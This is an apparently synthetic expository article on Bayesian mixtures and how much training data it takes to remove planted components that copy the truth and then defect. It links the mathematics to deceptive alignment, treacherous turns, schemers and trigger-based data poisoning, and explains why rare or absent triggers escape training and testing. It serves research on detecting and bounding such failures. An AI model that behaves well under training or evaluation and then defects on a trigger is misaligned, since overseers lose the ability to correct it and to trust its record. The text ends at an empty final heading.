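# How fast training data overwhelms adversarially planted components in a learned mixture

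## What is a planted component, and what does training do to its weight?

A Bayesian mixture predicts by taking a weighted average of the forecasts of many hypotheses, called components. Each component assigns a probability to every possible next observation, given everything observed so far. After each observation, the mixture shifts weight towards the components that gave that observation a higher probability. Over time, the components that predict better come to dominate the average.

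A planted component causes difficulty when it predicts as well as the best components for a long time and then predicts wrongly at a chosen moment. Until then, its record gives the learner no reason to lower its weight, and the wrong prediction may come when an error would do great harm. How much data it takes to remove the weight of such components, and whether any finite amount is enough, depend on their initial weight and on how often their predictions differ from the truth.

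### Bayes' rule on three hypotheses

Suppose a machine prints yes or no once a minute, and a learner holds three hypotheses about it. "High" gives yes a probability of 3/4 every time, "Even" gives it 1/2, and "Low" gives it 1/4. The prior weight of a component is its share of belief before any data arrive; let it be 1/3 for each. The likelihood of a component is the probability it gave to the data that did arrive, which for a sequence is the product of its step-by-step probabilities. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior weight, the share of belief after the data:

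posterior weight of h = (prior weight of h × likelihood of h) ÷ (the same product, summed over all components)

If the first print is yes, the products are 1/4 for High, 1/6 for Even and 1/12 for Low. They add up to 1/2, and dividing each by 1/2 gives posterior weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The mixture's next forecast of yes is then 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/6 × 1/4, or 7/12. Three more prints, worked the same way, give this:

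| Data so far | High | Even | Low | Mixture's probability of yes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| yes | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.583 |
| yes, yes | 0.643 | 0.286 | 0.071 | 0.643 |
| yes, yes, no | 0.450 | 0.400 | 0.150 | 0.575 |
| yes, yes, no, yes | 0.587 | 0.348 | 0.065 | 0.630 |

Because the mixture is a weighted sum, the probability it gives to any sequence of data is at least any one component's probability multiplied by that component's prior weight. High gave the four prints a joint probability of 0.105, which multiplied by its prior weight of one third is 0.035, less than the 0.060 the mixture gave them. This property is called dominance, and Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, ranks it as a mixture's most important property. The general bounds on the mixture's errors depend on it.

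For comparing two components it is easier to drop the rescaling and follow their ratio. The log-odds of the truth over a rival is the logarithm of the ratio of their weights, and each observation adds one term to it:

log-odds after n observations = ln(prior weight of truth ÷ prior weight of rival) + the sum, over the n observations, of ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is the probability of the observation under the truth, and q is its probability under the rival. If High is the truth and Even the rival, each yes adds 0.405 and each no subtracts 0.693. Three yeses and a no add up to 0.52, which corresponds to odds of 27 to 16, the ratio of the two weights in the last row of the table.

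How much one observation adds on average, when the truth generates the data, is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, written d:

d = the sum, over possible observations x, of p(x) × ln(p(x) ÷ q(x))

For High against Even, d is 0.75 × 0.405 − 0.25 × 0.693, or about 0.131. A hundred observations therefore add 13.1 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 480,000 to one. The divergence is zero when two components give the same probabilities and positive whenever they differ. Because it is an average, particular data can still favour the wrong component. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) describes a learner with two hypotheses, a fair coin and an endless string of ones. If the coin is fair, it still produces ten ones in a row about once in a thousand tries, and such a run multiplies the odds in favour of the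 wrong hypothesis by 1,024. The first zero then permanently eliminates the wrong hypothesis.

All of this assumes realizability, which means that the truth is one of the components and has a prior weight above zero. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, warn that this assumption is essential in general. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, make it the first assumption of their theorems about a learner that imitates a human demonstrator. They concede that it will fail in many practical settings, because a computer model of a person never matches the person exactly.

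### A component that copies the truth

A planted component is a hypothesis that predicts like the truth except at moments chosen to cause harm, when it defects by predicting or acting differently from the truth. This choice of moment distinguishes it from an ordinary bad hypothesis like Even, which is a little wrong at every step and so tends to lose weight throughout training.

Suppose High is true and has prior weight w = 0.02. A planted component has prior weight m = 0.04. Other hypotheses, all steadily wrong like Even and Low, share the remaining 0.94. For the first 1,000 prints, the planted component gives yes a probability of 3/4, the same as High. At print 1,001, it gives yes a probability of 1/100.

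The log-odds of High over the planted component start at ln(0.02 ÷ 0.04), or −0.693. Both components assign the same probability, either 3/4 or 1/4, to each of the first 1,000 prints, so each print adds ln 1, or zero, to the log-odds. After 1,000 prints, the planted component therefore still has twice the weight of High, the true component. Over the same prints, High gains on Even by a factor of around 10^57. Extending this stretch to a million prints would increase High's gain on Even but leave its log-odds over the planted component unchanged.

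Training on good data leaves the planted component's odds against the truth unchanged but raises its share of the whole mixture, making it the heaviest component. As the other hypotheses lose their combined weight of 0.94, High and the planted component gain it in proportion to the weight they already have. High rises from 2 per cent to about 33 per cent, and the planted component from 4 per cent to about 67 per cent.

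At print 1,001 the mixture gives yes a probability of 0.26, where the truth gives 0.75. A maximum a posteriori (MAP) learner, which predicts with the single component of highest posterior weight, does worse. It would have followed the planted component all along without a visible fault, and would now give yes a probability of 0.01. If a yes appears, the planted component falls to under 3 per cent of the weight. A no, which has probability 0.25 under High, would raise it to 89 per cent. The data start to distinguish the two components only when their predictions differ, and by then the learner has already made the bad forecast.

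The prior fixes the planted-to-true ratio, m divided by w, at 2 in this case, and the 1,000 prints could not change it.

### Why alignment researchers ask

Interest in such components comes mostly from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "inner alignment" for the problem of making a trained system's aims match the objective it was trained on. The worst case it describes is a system that performs well in training because good performance protects it from modification. In the paper's toy example, a robot crosses a small grid five times, and training can correct it only after either of the first two crossings. Training favours corner A, but the robot's goal is corner B. If it heads for B at once, training corrects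 it and it reaches B only once; if it goes to A twice and then switches, it reaches B three times. Hubinger and colleagues call the switch defection and connect its extreme form with the "treacherous turn" in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. On the log-odds account, the two training crossings contribute zero, because a robot whose goal was corner A would have made the same moves.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes inner alignment as a problem in which the learned objective and the training cost have to agree only on the training data. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) concludes that finite feedback cannot guarantee that good behaviour will last outside the conditions of training. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers several motives a trained system might have, including that of a "schemer", which behaves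 well as a means to some later goal. All of these motives produce close to the best-scoring behaviour, so which one emerges depends on what the piece calls implicit priors. This is like the flat-odds example, with motives in place of coin biases, but neural network training is not literally Bayesian updating, so the analogy needs its own evidence.

The arithmetic is the same whether or not the component has motives. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a 2021 essay on what a mathematical treatment would have to cover, uses "treacherous turn" for any case where a system does well in training and then competently pursues unwanted goals after deployment, whether or not it intended to deceive. The essay also explains that ordinary measures of accuracy are a poor guide here, because a guarantee that errors are very rare still allows one at a very important time.

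An attacker can plant a component in a mixture, for instance by slipping examples into the training data that pair a trigger with the behaviour the attacker wants (data poisoning). This is worse for the learner than flat odds, since each poisoned example adds log-odds in the planted component's favour. A harmful component can also get in without an attacker, because a learner will choose a broad class of hypotheses to try to include the truth, and a broad class can also include harmful hypotheses. If the class contains every program up to a certain length, as a universal prior in effect does, then it contains both an honest program and variants that run the honest program until some date and do something else afterwards. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* makes the argument in terms of search, saying that harmful hypotheses may be a tiny fraction of the space, but a powerful search narrows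 the space to the few points that score very well, some of which are harmful.

### Weight, error and the last error

One may want to know how much weight the planted components hold, how far the mixture's predictions are from the truth, or when the mixture will make its last mistake. Answers to these questions come apart more than one might expect, and a class of hypotheses that Poland and Hutter constructed shows how far. The true sequence is an endless run of ones. There are N hypotheses of equal prior weight. One of them predicts ones for ever. Each of the others predicts ones up to a step of its own and zeros from then on, so that one defects at step 1, another at step 2, and so on. Because every prediction is certain, a single defection brings a component's weight to zero. With N = 1,000, Bayes' rule gives the following:

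| Step | Weight of planted components just before it | Probability the mixture gives to the wrong symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 501 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 901 | 99% | 1% |
| 991 | 90% | 10% |
| 999 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% |

For most of the run, planted components hold almost all the weight, but the predictions are still excellent because only one of these components deviates from the truth at any given step. The prediction error stays within one percentage point for 901 steps, then exceeds it for the next 98.

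Theory gives its weakest guarantees about a planted component's weight. A participant in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Michael Cohen's 2021 post presenting the imitation learner to alignment researchers, points out that the inverse of the truth's posterior weight never rises in expectation. Data from the truth will therefore seldom push the truth's weight far down. But no theorem can guarantee that a planted component loses weight while its predictions agree with the truth's. Cohen and colleagues describe the same staggered pattern as an extreme case in which the truth's weight rises very slightly at each step. If half the components had confidently predicted the wrong symbol at once, the truth's weight would have nearly doubled in a single step.

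The mixture's error has a much stronger guarantee. Hutter remarks that the aim is to predict the next symbol well, not to identify the true hypothesis. He shows that on a deterministic sequence, the probabilities the mixture gives to wrong symbols add up to at most ln(1/w) over all time. In the example, w is 1/1,000, so the bound is 6.9, and the actual sum is about 6.5. For random sequences, Poland and Hutter give the same bound on the expected sum of squared errors. They add that this bound doesn't imply a rate of convergence, since errors need not shrink steadily. In the table, the errors grow 500-fold before they vanish.

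A limit on the total error therefore does not determine when the last error occurs. Suppose the 999 planted components all defected together at step 1,000,000. The mixture would predict perfectly for 999,999 steps and then give the wrong symbol a probability of 99.9 per cent. Its total error would be 0.999, far less than in the staggered case, but that one step might matter more than all the others combined. Participants in the discussion of Cohen's post worried about this kind of coordination.

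Some papers study later errors directly. *Prediction with eventual almost sure guarantees* (2020) examines when a predictor will make only finitely many errors with probability 1. This guarantees that the errors eventually stop, but doesn't specify when. In *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (2007), Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber bound the loss still to come after a given stretch of data. The bound depends on the complexity of the truth given those data and on how untypical the data were. A learner cannot work out its current error from its own record because, as Lattimore and colleagues observe, the calculation requires knowing the truth. They construct estimates from the learner's observations that exceed the real error with high probability, but the formulas also contain w, which the learner usually does not know either.

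## How fast does the weight fall when the component predicts differently from the truth?

Once a planted component's predictions differ from the truth's, each observation shifts the odds between the two. Suppose they differ at every step and by the same amount, so that each observation adds d to the truth's log-odds on average. The log-odds start at −ln(m ÷ w), and after n observations they average nd − ln(m ÷ w). To bring the planted-to-true odds down to a target t, the learner therefore needs about

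n ≈ (ln(m ÷ w) + ln(1 ÷ t)) ÷ d

observations.

Suppose the prior odds are 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one, in favour of the planted component. A prior that halves a component's weight for every extra bit in its description would give these odds if the planted component's description were 20 bits shorter than the truth's. If d is 0.01 nats (units of natural logarithm), the two weights are equal after about 1,390 observations, since ln(2^20) is 13.86. Reaching odds of 1 to 1,000 takes another ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats, which adds about 690 observations and brings the total to about 2,080.

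The formula depends on the prior odds only through their logarithm, so raising them from 2^20 to 2^40 only doubles the time to parity. That time is inversely proportional to the divergence d. At prior odds of 2^20 and a d of 0.001, parity takes 13,900 observations. d is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between the predictions. If the truth gives yes a probability of 0.75, as High did, a rival that gives it 0.686 has a d of about 0.01. A rival half as far away, at 0.718, has a d of about 0.0026 and takes nearly four times as much data to remove.

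### How far the data can stray from the average

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask whether a Bayesian learner's beliefs could be used to bound the risk of an AI system's actions. They point out that for independent data, the central limit theorem would give a rate of convergence if the steps in the log-odds had finite and uniformly bounded variances.

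The number of observations needed depends heavily on the variance of the log-odds. Against the rival at 0.686, a yes adds 0.089 to the truth's log-odds and a no subtracts 0.228. These steps have a standard deviation of 0.137, about 14 times their mean. After 2,080 observations the log-odds average 6.9, in line with the formula, but their standard deviation is 6.3, so the planted component still has roughly one chance in seven of outweighing the truth. By the normal approximation, a 99 per cent chance that the planted component's odds against the truth are at or below 1 to 1,000 requires about 4,200 observations, twice the number calculated from the average.

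### Ville's inequality

A guarantee that needs no approximation comes from following the ratio of planted to true weight itself, without the logarithm. Each observation x multiplies this ratio by q(x) ÷ p(x), where p is the truth's probability and q the planted component's. When the truth generates the data, the expected multiplier is

the sum, over possible observations x, of p(x) × q(x) ÷ p(x) = the sum of q(x) = 1

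Suppose High is true and Even is the rival. A yes has probability 0.75 and multiplies Even's ratio by 2/3, while a no has probability 0.25 and multiplies it by 2, so the expected multiplier is 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 2 = 1. The ratio is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present value. (The expected multiplier is below 1 if the rival gives some probability to observations that the truth rules out.) *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) gives the same short proof for posterior odds in general.

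The ratio's expected value stays constant even though the log-odds move steadily towards the truth. After 100 prints, Even's ratio to High has typically fallen to about two millionths of its starting value, but a few very unlikely sequences, with far too many noes, raise it enough to keep the expected value unchanged.

Jean Ville's inequality (1939) limits how likely such sequences are. The probability that a non-negative martingale ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1 ÷ c. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the example of a gambler making a series of fair bets, whose chance of ever doubling their money is at most one half. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain that the comparison with gambling is exact because the likelihood ratio of a rival to the truth is the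 wealth of a gambler who bets on the rival at the truth's odds. So if the planted-to-true ratio starts at 2^20, the probability that data from the truth will ever push it to 2^30 is at most 1 in 1,024.

The bound holds at all times at once, so a learner can check the weights after each observation and stop whenever it likes without weakening the guarantee. A gambler's total is still a martingale when the stake is split among many rivals, so the inequality applies to the combined weight m however many planted components share it. If the group consists of everything except the truth, the inequality limits the probability that the truth's weight ever falls to a given level. A truth that starts with half the weight has at most one chance in three of ever falling to a quarter, because the odds against it would have to triple.

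*The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (De la Peña, Ly and colleagues, 2026) shows how cautious the limit is by turning the inequality into an equation. The added terms include the amount by which the process overshoots the threshold when it crosses and the value that remains on paths that have not crossed. For High and Even, the chance that Even's ratio ever doubles is at least 1/4, since a first print of no is enough, and Ville's limit is 1/2. The actual chance lies between the two because the ratio often jumps past 2.

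For a planted component that has not yet defected, the limit is far too cautious, since the ratio has not moved. Ville's inequality limits the harm that good data can do, but it does not guarantee that the ratio falls, and a ratio that stayed at a million to one forever would satisfy it. It also assumes that the truth generates the data, so it gives no protection against an attacker who writes some of the examples.

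### An exponential bound

To show that the ratio falls, one can follow its square root. Taking the square root reduces the influence of the rare, very large values that held the expectation at 1. The expected square root of one multiplier is the Hellinger affinity:

ρ = the sum, over possible observations x, of √(p(x) × q(x))

The affinity is 1 when the two components make the same prediction and less than 1 otherwise. It gives a measure of distance, the Hellinger distance h, through h² = 2(1 − ρ). With independent data, each observation multiplies the expected square root by ρ, so after n observations it is √(m ÷ w) × ρ^n. A non-negative quantity rarely exceeds its expectation by a large factor, and therefore

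probability that the ratio is t or more ≤ √(m ÷ (w × t)) × ρ^n

Because the square root never increases in expectation, Ville's inequality applies to it from step n onwards. The same right-hand side therefore bounds the probability that the ratio is at least t at step n or any later step.

For the rival at 0.686, ln(1 ÷ ρ) is 0.00254, about a quarter of d. Solving for a failure probability of 1 per cent gives about 5,900 observations.

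| What the learner wants, starting from 2^20 to 1 | Observations |
|---|---|
| Average log-odds equivalent to 1 to 1,000 | 2,080 |
| Odds of 1 to 1,000 or lower with 99 per cent probability (normal approximation) | 4,200 |
| The same odds with at least 99 per cent probability, then and at all later times (proved) | 5,900 |

The proved guarantee requires a little under three times as much data as the average. All three figures still grow with the logarithm of the prior odds.

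The average is more misleading when a component defects sharply. The planted component in the earlier example started with twice the truth's weight and gave yes a probability of 0.01 where the truth gave 0.75. Its d at each defection is 2.9, so the average formula suggests that three defections would bring its odds against the truth down to 1 to 1,000. But a no, which the truth produces a quarter of the time, multiplies those odds by four. Direct calculation shows that reaching the target with 99 per cent probability takes nine defections. The Hellinger bound gives 16, which is higher than necessary but safe, and the bound still works when d is infinite, as it is for a rival that gives probability zero to something that can happen.

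### From one rival to infinitely many

When there are many rival components, there is an extra risk that one of them may fit the data by chance. The square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots, so we can bound each rival separately and add the bounds. If 1,024 planted components share the weight m equally and all have affinity ρ or less, the total bound is √1,024, or 32, times larger than for a single component with weight m. With the numbers above, that adds about 1,400 observations to the 5,900.

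Walker (2004), in *New Approaches to Bayesian Consistency*, proves that Bayesian inference with a countable list of hypotheses is consistent if the square roots of the prior weights have a finite sum and the prior gives weight to hypotheses arbitrarily close to the truth. Weights that halve from one hypothesis to the next meet the first condition. Weights proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on don't, even though their total is finite, because their square roots are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which have an infinite sum.

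Bengio and colleagues reach a weaker conclusion without that condition. If the data are independent, the list of distinct hypotheses is countable, and the true hypothesis has positive prior weight, then with probability 1 the true hypothesis's posterior weight tends to 1, and from some step on it remains the heaviest component. They do not say how late that step may be.

The basic formula fails when there is a continuum of hypotheses. If the learner spreads its belief evenly over every possible bias between 0 and 1, the exact value 0.75 has prior weight zero, so ln(m ÷ w) is infinite. Instead, w has to be the weight of the hypotheses near the truth.

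Lorraine Schwartz showed how to do this. Schwartz (1965), in *On Bayes Procedures*, takes a neighbourhood of the truth and gives two conditions under which the posterior weight outside it goes to zero:

- The prior gives positive weight to the hypotheses within any given KL divergence of the truth, however small. Statisticians call this KL support.
- There is a test that tells the truth from everything outside the neighbourhood, with both kinds of error becoming rare as data accumulate, at a speed that does not depend on which outside hypothesis is the real one.

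The proof compares how fast the likelihood of the rival hypotheses falls with how fast the likelihood of hypotheses near the truth falls. Any test that can distinguish the truth from its rivals can be made very reliable by splitting the data into blocks, running the test on each, and averaging the results. The chance of a wrong overall result then falls exponentially with the number of blocks, and so does the rivals' total likelihood relative to the truth's. KL support keeps the total likelihood of hypotheses near the truth from falling as fast. Hypotheses within ε of the truth lose only about ε per observation in log-likelihood, and since ε can be as small as one likes, their total likelihood eventually exceeds the rivals'.

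The posterior can converge on the truth without KL support. Kleijn (2017), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, gives the example of data that fall in an interval of known width and unknown position. Shifting the interval even slightly rules out some observations that occur, which makes the divergence infinite, so no prior can satisfy Schwartz's condition. The posterior still converges on the right position. KL support without a suitable test guarantees only a coarse kind of convergence. Bariletto and Walker (2025), in *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*, know of one construction in which Hellinger convergence then fails.

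### The posterior contraction theorem

Schwartz's theorem describes the limit and gives no sample size. In *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions*, Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart (2000) let the neighbourhood shrink as data arrive and ask how fast it can shrink while still holding nearly all the posterior weight. Their theorem allows the radius after n independent observations to be, up to a constant factor, any ε that shrinks more slowly than 1/√n and meets three conditions.

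| Condition | In symbols | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Prior mass near the truth | mass near truth ≥ exp(−C × n × ε²) | n at least ln(1 ÷ mass) ÷ (C × ε²) |
| Number of distinguishable alternatives | ln D ≤ n × ε² | n at least ln D ÷ ε² |
| Leftover mass | mass left out ≤ exp(−(C + 4) × n × ε²) | a very light remainder |

The first row is the basic rate with w replaced by the prior mass near the truth and d replaced by ε². "Near" means that the KL divergence from the truth and the average squared log-likelihood ratio are both at most ε². The less mass the prior puts near the truth, the longer the wait, in proportion to the logarithm of the inverse of that mass. The constant C must be the same in both rows where it appears.

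D is the largest number of hypotheses one can choose so that any two are at least ε apart. It matters because the proof tests the truth against each alternative and then combines the tests, and each test could reject the truth by mistake. The probability that a single test errs falls exponentially in n × ε². If ln D is no larger than n × ε², errors remain rare even when added up across all the tests.

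For classes with infinitely many distinguishable hypotheses, the theorem allows the learner to leave part of the class out of the count. The proof uses no tests for that part, only the martingale property, by which data from the truth never raise the expected likelihood ratio of those hypotheses to the truth. Their total initial weight must therefore be at least exp(4 × n × ε²) times smaller than that of the region near the truth, so a heavy planted component cannot be left out of the count.

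*Bayesian nonparametric statistics, St-Flour lecture notes* (2024) states a version with separate radii for the number of alternatives and for the prior mass. The posterior contracts at the slower of the two rates, so fast contraction requires both a small enough class and a well-placed prior.

### A machine of unknown bias

Suppose the machine prints yes with probability 0.75, and the learner starts with a uniform prior over all biases from 0 to 1. Let ε be a Hellinger distance of 0.05, which near 0.75 corresponds to a difference in bias of about 0.043.

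At most 32 biases fit between 0 and 1 with every two at least 0.05 apart, so the condition on the number of alternatives requires ln 32 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,390 prints. The biases close enough to the truth form an interval about 0.043 wide, and its prior mass is also about 0.043. With C set to 1, the condition on prior mass requires about 1,260 prints. No biases need to be excluded. These figures give only the scale, because the theorem is asymptotic and does not fix the constant in front of the radius. Bayes' rule does better in this case than the figures suggest, since after 1,390 prints the posterior standard deviation of the bias is about 0.012.

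Halving ε to 0.025 raises the first requirement to about 6,600 prints. This is somewhat more than four times as many, because the logarithm of the number of alternatives also grows as ε shrinks. Ghosal and colleagues remove this extra growth with a refined theorem, in which they count only the alternatives in a shell around the truth and compare the shell's prior mass with that of the centre. The radius then shrinks as 1 ÷ √n for models with a fixed number of parameters, under regularity conditions.

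A bad prior delays this learner only temporarily. Suppose the prior density between 0.65 and 0.85 were 2^20 times lower than elsewhere. The strongest competing hypotheses would be at 0.65, where d is 0.023, and by the basic formula it would take about 600 prints to overcome their advantage. After that, the low prior density would have almost no effect. *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning* (2026) contrasts this with nonparametric models, where hypotheses have no fixed number of parameters and the rate itself depends heavily on the prior.

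Learning is slower in larger classes, even with a good prior. Ghosal and colleagues consider all decreasing densities on an interval, with a fixed upper limit on their height. The logarithm of the number of distinguishable alternatives grows as 1 ÷ ε. The best possible radius shrinks as 1 ÷ n^(1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four.

Contraction to a small radius may not remove every planted component. A component that differs from the truth on one observation in a thousand is within a Hellinger distance of 0.045 of the truth. This is inside the radius of 0.05 used above, and the theorem does not distinguish between hypotheses inside the radius.

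### Where the argument needs independent data

Bayes' rule and the log-odds sum hold for any sequence, provided that p and q are the probabilities of the next observation given everything before it. The martingale argument and Ville's inequality do too; Ramdas and colleagues explicitly allow observations that are neither independent nor identically distributed. The Hellinger bound also holds if the affinity, given the past, is at most ρ at every step. A planted component that matches the truth until it defects has an affinity of 1 before then, so the bound does not improve during that time.

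Other steps assume that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. These steps are the use of a single number d, which treats every observation as equally informative, the normal approximation, Schwartz's blocks and the contraction theorem. Bengio and colleagues point out that their result, that the truth's weight tends to 1, can fail without this assumption.

Weaker assumptions are sometimes enough. Schwartz remarks that similar results follow for weakly dependent data, such as certain Markov processes, in which the next observation depends only on the present state. Ghosal and van der Vaart (2007), in *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions for Noniid Observations*, extend the contraction theorem to several cases, including Markov processes and some time series. For observations that are independent but follow different distributions, the paper averages the squared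 Hellinger distances over all n observations. A component that differs sharply from the truth on only ten of 10,000 observations is therefore very close to it by this measure.

For an arbitrary sequence, the sum of the per-step divergences replaces n × d, and this sum can stay bounded however long the data run. If a component's predictions approach the truth's so quickly that the divergence starts at 0.01 and halves at each step, the truth's expected total gain in log-odds never exceeds 0.02. A planted component that starts with a million times the truth's weight would keep nearly all of that advantage.

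## What if it misbehaves only where training data rarely or never look?

Training data can change a planted component's odds only through the inputs they contain. Suppose that each observation now consists of an input, such as a question, and an output that the components try to predict from it. The planted component predicts like the truth on every input except its triggers, which make up a fraction r of the training inputs. An ordinary input adds nothing to the log-odds, so the average per observation is

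d = r × (divergence on a trigger)

and the number of observations in the basic rate formula grows in proportion to 1 ÷ r. The component's behaviour on inputs outside the training distribution does not enter d at all.

### A trigger that occurs once in a million inputs

The planted component from the first example has a divergence of 2.9 at each defection, so if r is one in a million, d is 0.0000029. By the average formula, about 2.6 million inputs should take its odds from 2 to 1 in favour to 1,000 to 1 against. But all the evidence comes from the few inputs that contain the trigger. The chance that 2.6 million inputs contain no trigger is 7 per cent, and in that case the odds stay at 2 to 1. Seeing the nine defections that gave 99 per cent certainty takes nine million inputs on average.

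A learner can take a long time to encounter the trigger even once. If a fraction r of inputs contain the trigger, the chance that n independent random inputs all miss it is (1 − r)^n, which is very nearly e^(−nr) when r is small. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one encounter, n × r must be about ln 20, or 3, so a trigger rate of one in a million requires about 3 million inputs. For a rate of one in a thousand, *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives 2,996 tests for a 95 per cent chance and 4,606 for 99 per cent. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to bound a failure rate. After n runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is about 3 ÷ n, so showing at that confidence level that a program fails at most once in a billion runs takes about 3 billion runs without a failure.

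If the planted component makes its predictions with certainty, the first training input that triggers its misbehavior reduces its weight to zero, however large its prior weight. Many such components with different triggers lose their combined weight more gradually. If each is triggered by a fraction r of inputs, about e^(−nr) of their combined weight remains on average after n inputs. When r is one in a million, 37 per cent remains after a million inputs and 5 per cent after 3 million. Reducing the average combined odds from 2^20:1 to 1:1,000 takes about 20.8 million inputs.

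A clean record, meaning a test that finds no harmful answers, is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares the hypothesis that a model gives harmful answers at a certain rate with the hypothesis that it does so at half that rate. With 520 test prompts, a clean record divides the odds of the higher rate by almost 14 if that rate is 1 in 100, but only by about 1.3 if it is 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 100,000, the odds hardly change. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean record cannot halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

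### When the trigger never occurs

If r is zero in training, the planted component and the truth have equal likelihoods, as they did over the first 1,000 prints of the first example. The ratio of their weights therefore stays at m ÷ w no matter how much data arrives, even if realizability and independence hold. Bengio and colleagues' proof that the truth's weight tends to 1 doesn't apply here, because it assumes distinct hypotheses and these two describe the training data identically.

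Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, make a similar point about statistical learning in general. Outside the training distribution's support, roughly the set of inputs it can produce, the output probabilities could take any values without affecting the training data, so no sample can estimate them. Chen and Xia therefore compare each new input with nearby training inputs, which gives a useful bound if the learner's predictions change only gradually between inputs. A planted component can switch abruptly at its trigger, which makes the bound very loose.

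Learning about unfamiliar inputs is still possible under stronger assumptions. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) argues that worst-case analyses are often too pessimistic, because training and deployment inputs may share some deeper structure even if they don't overlap. In a Bayesian mixture, such an assumption belongs in the prior. It can make m ÷ w small before training starts, but the training data cannot be used to test it against a component that agrees with the truth on every training input.

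### A sample bound for a finite class

A standard theorem of learning theory gives the amount of data that removes every hypothesis with more than a given error rate. Let H be a finite class of hypotheses that contains the truth, with |H| members, each of which gives one definite output for each input. Let δ be the probability of failure that the learner will accept. If the training inputs are independent draws from one distribution and

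n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1 ÷ δ)) ÷ r

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits all n examples is wrong on at most a fraction r of inputs from that distribution.

The proof, as *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) sets it out, takes three steps:

1. A hypothesis that is wrong on more than a fraction r of inputs gets all n examples right with probability at most (1 − r)^n, which is at most e^(−nr).
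2. There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the probability that any of them fits all the data is at most |H| × e^(−nr).
3. Setting this to at most δ and taking logarithms gives the bound.

*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) traces the theorem to Valiant's 1984 work. The bound covers every hypothesis that fits the data, so it holds however the learner chooses among them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) interprets ln|H| as the description length of one member of the class. If all members have equal prior weight w, ln|H| also equals ln(1 ÷ w), so the theorem is closely related to the basic rate formula.

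Suppose H contains all programs of 100 binary digits, so that ln|H| is 69.3. With r at one in a million and δ at 0.05, the learner needs about 72 million examples, 24 times as many as it needs to encounter one known trigger once. For programs of 200 digits, it needs about 142 million. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* also gives a version with no upper limit on length, in which longer programs need more data. For a 100-digit program, it requires about 82 million examples.

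The theorem limits how often a surviving hypothesis can be wrong. It allows a planted component with a trigger rate of one in two million to survive the 72 million examples, even though the trigger would appear in them 36 times on average. The bound may be too cautious for that component, but it allows a component whose trigger is absent from the training distribution to survive at any n.

### The same hypotheses on different inputs

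The guarantee carries over to deployment only to the extent that the training and deployment distributions overlap. If no input is more than B times as likely in deployment as in training, a hypothesis that is wrong on a fraction r of training inputs is wrong on at most B × r of deployment inputs. If B is 1,000, keeping the deployment error rate to one in a million takes about 72 billion training examples, compared with 72 million if the two distributions were identical. If deployment includes inputs that could never appear in training, no finite B exists and the theorem gives no guarantee.

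A testing method from November 2026 needs the same condition. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next session with an AI system will show a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. The bound holds at all times at once, like Ville's inequality, so testers can stop as soon as it is low enough. On records of real coding sessions, the method took 3,045 sessions on average to certify that this probability was below 10 per cent. If testers don't draw tasks from the deployment distribution, the method weights each new failure by the ratio of the task's probabilities under the two distributions, and that ratio must be known and bounded.

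An opponent who chooses the inputs can defeat the guarantee without leaving the training distribution's support. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, point out that the opponent can find one input the learner gets wrong and repeat it. An error rate of one in a million then becomes 100 per cent, even though the truth is in the class.

Goldwasser and colleagues recover a guarantee by letting the learner abstain and by giving it the unlabeled deployment inputs before it makes predictions. Their algorithm first trains a classifier. It then searches the class for other classifiers that agree with the first on the training inputs but disagree with it on many deployment inputs, and it abstains wherever they disagree with it. With enough data, the learner makes few errors on the deployment inputs and seldom abstains on inputs like those in training. If all the deployment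 inputs are new, it may have to abstain on every one. The error bound shrinks roughly as 1/√n instead of the usual 1/n, and they prove that this slower rate is unavoidable.

This protects the learner against a trigger that becomes common in deployment, but a trigger that appears once in a million deployment inputs can still fall within the small error rate the guarantee allows.

### Testing a model from outside

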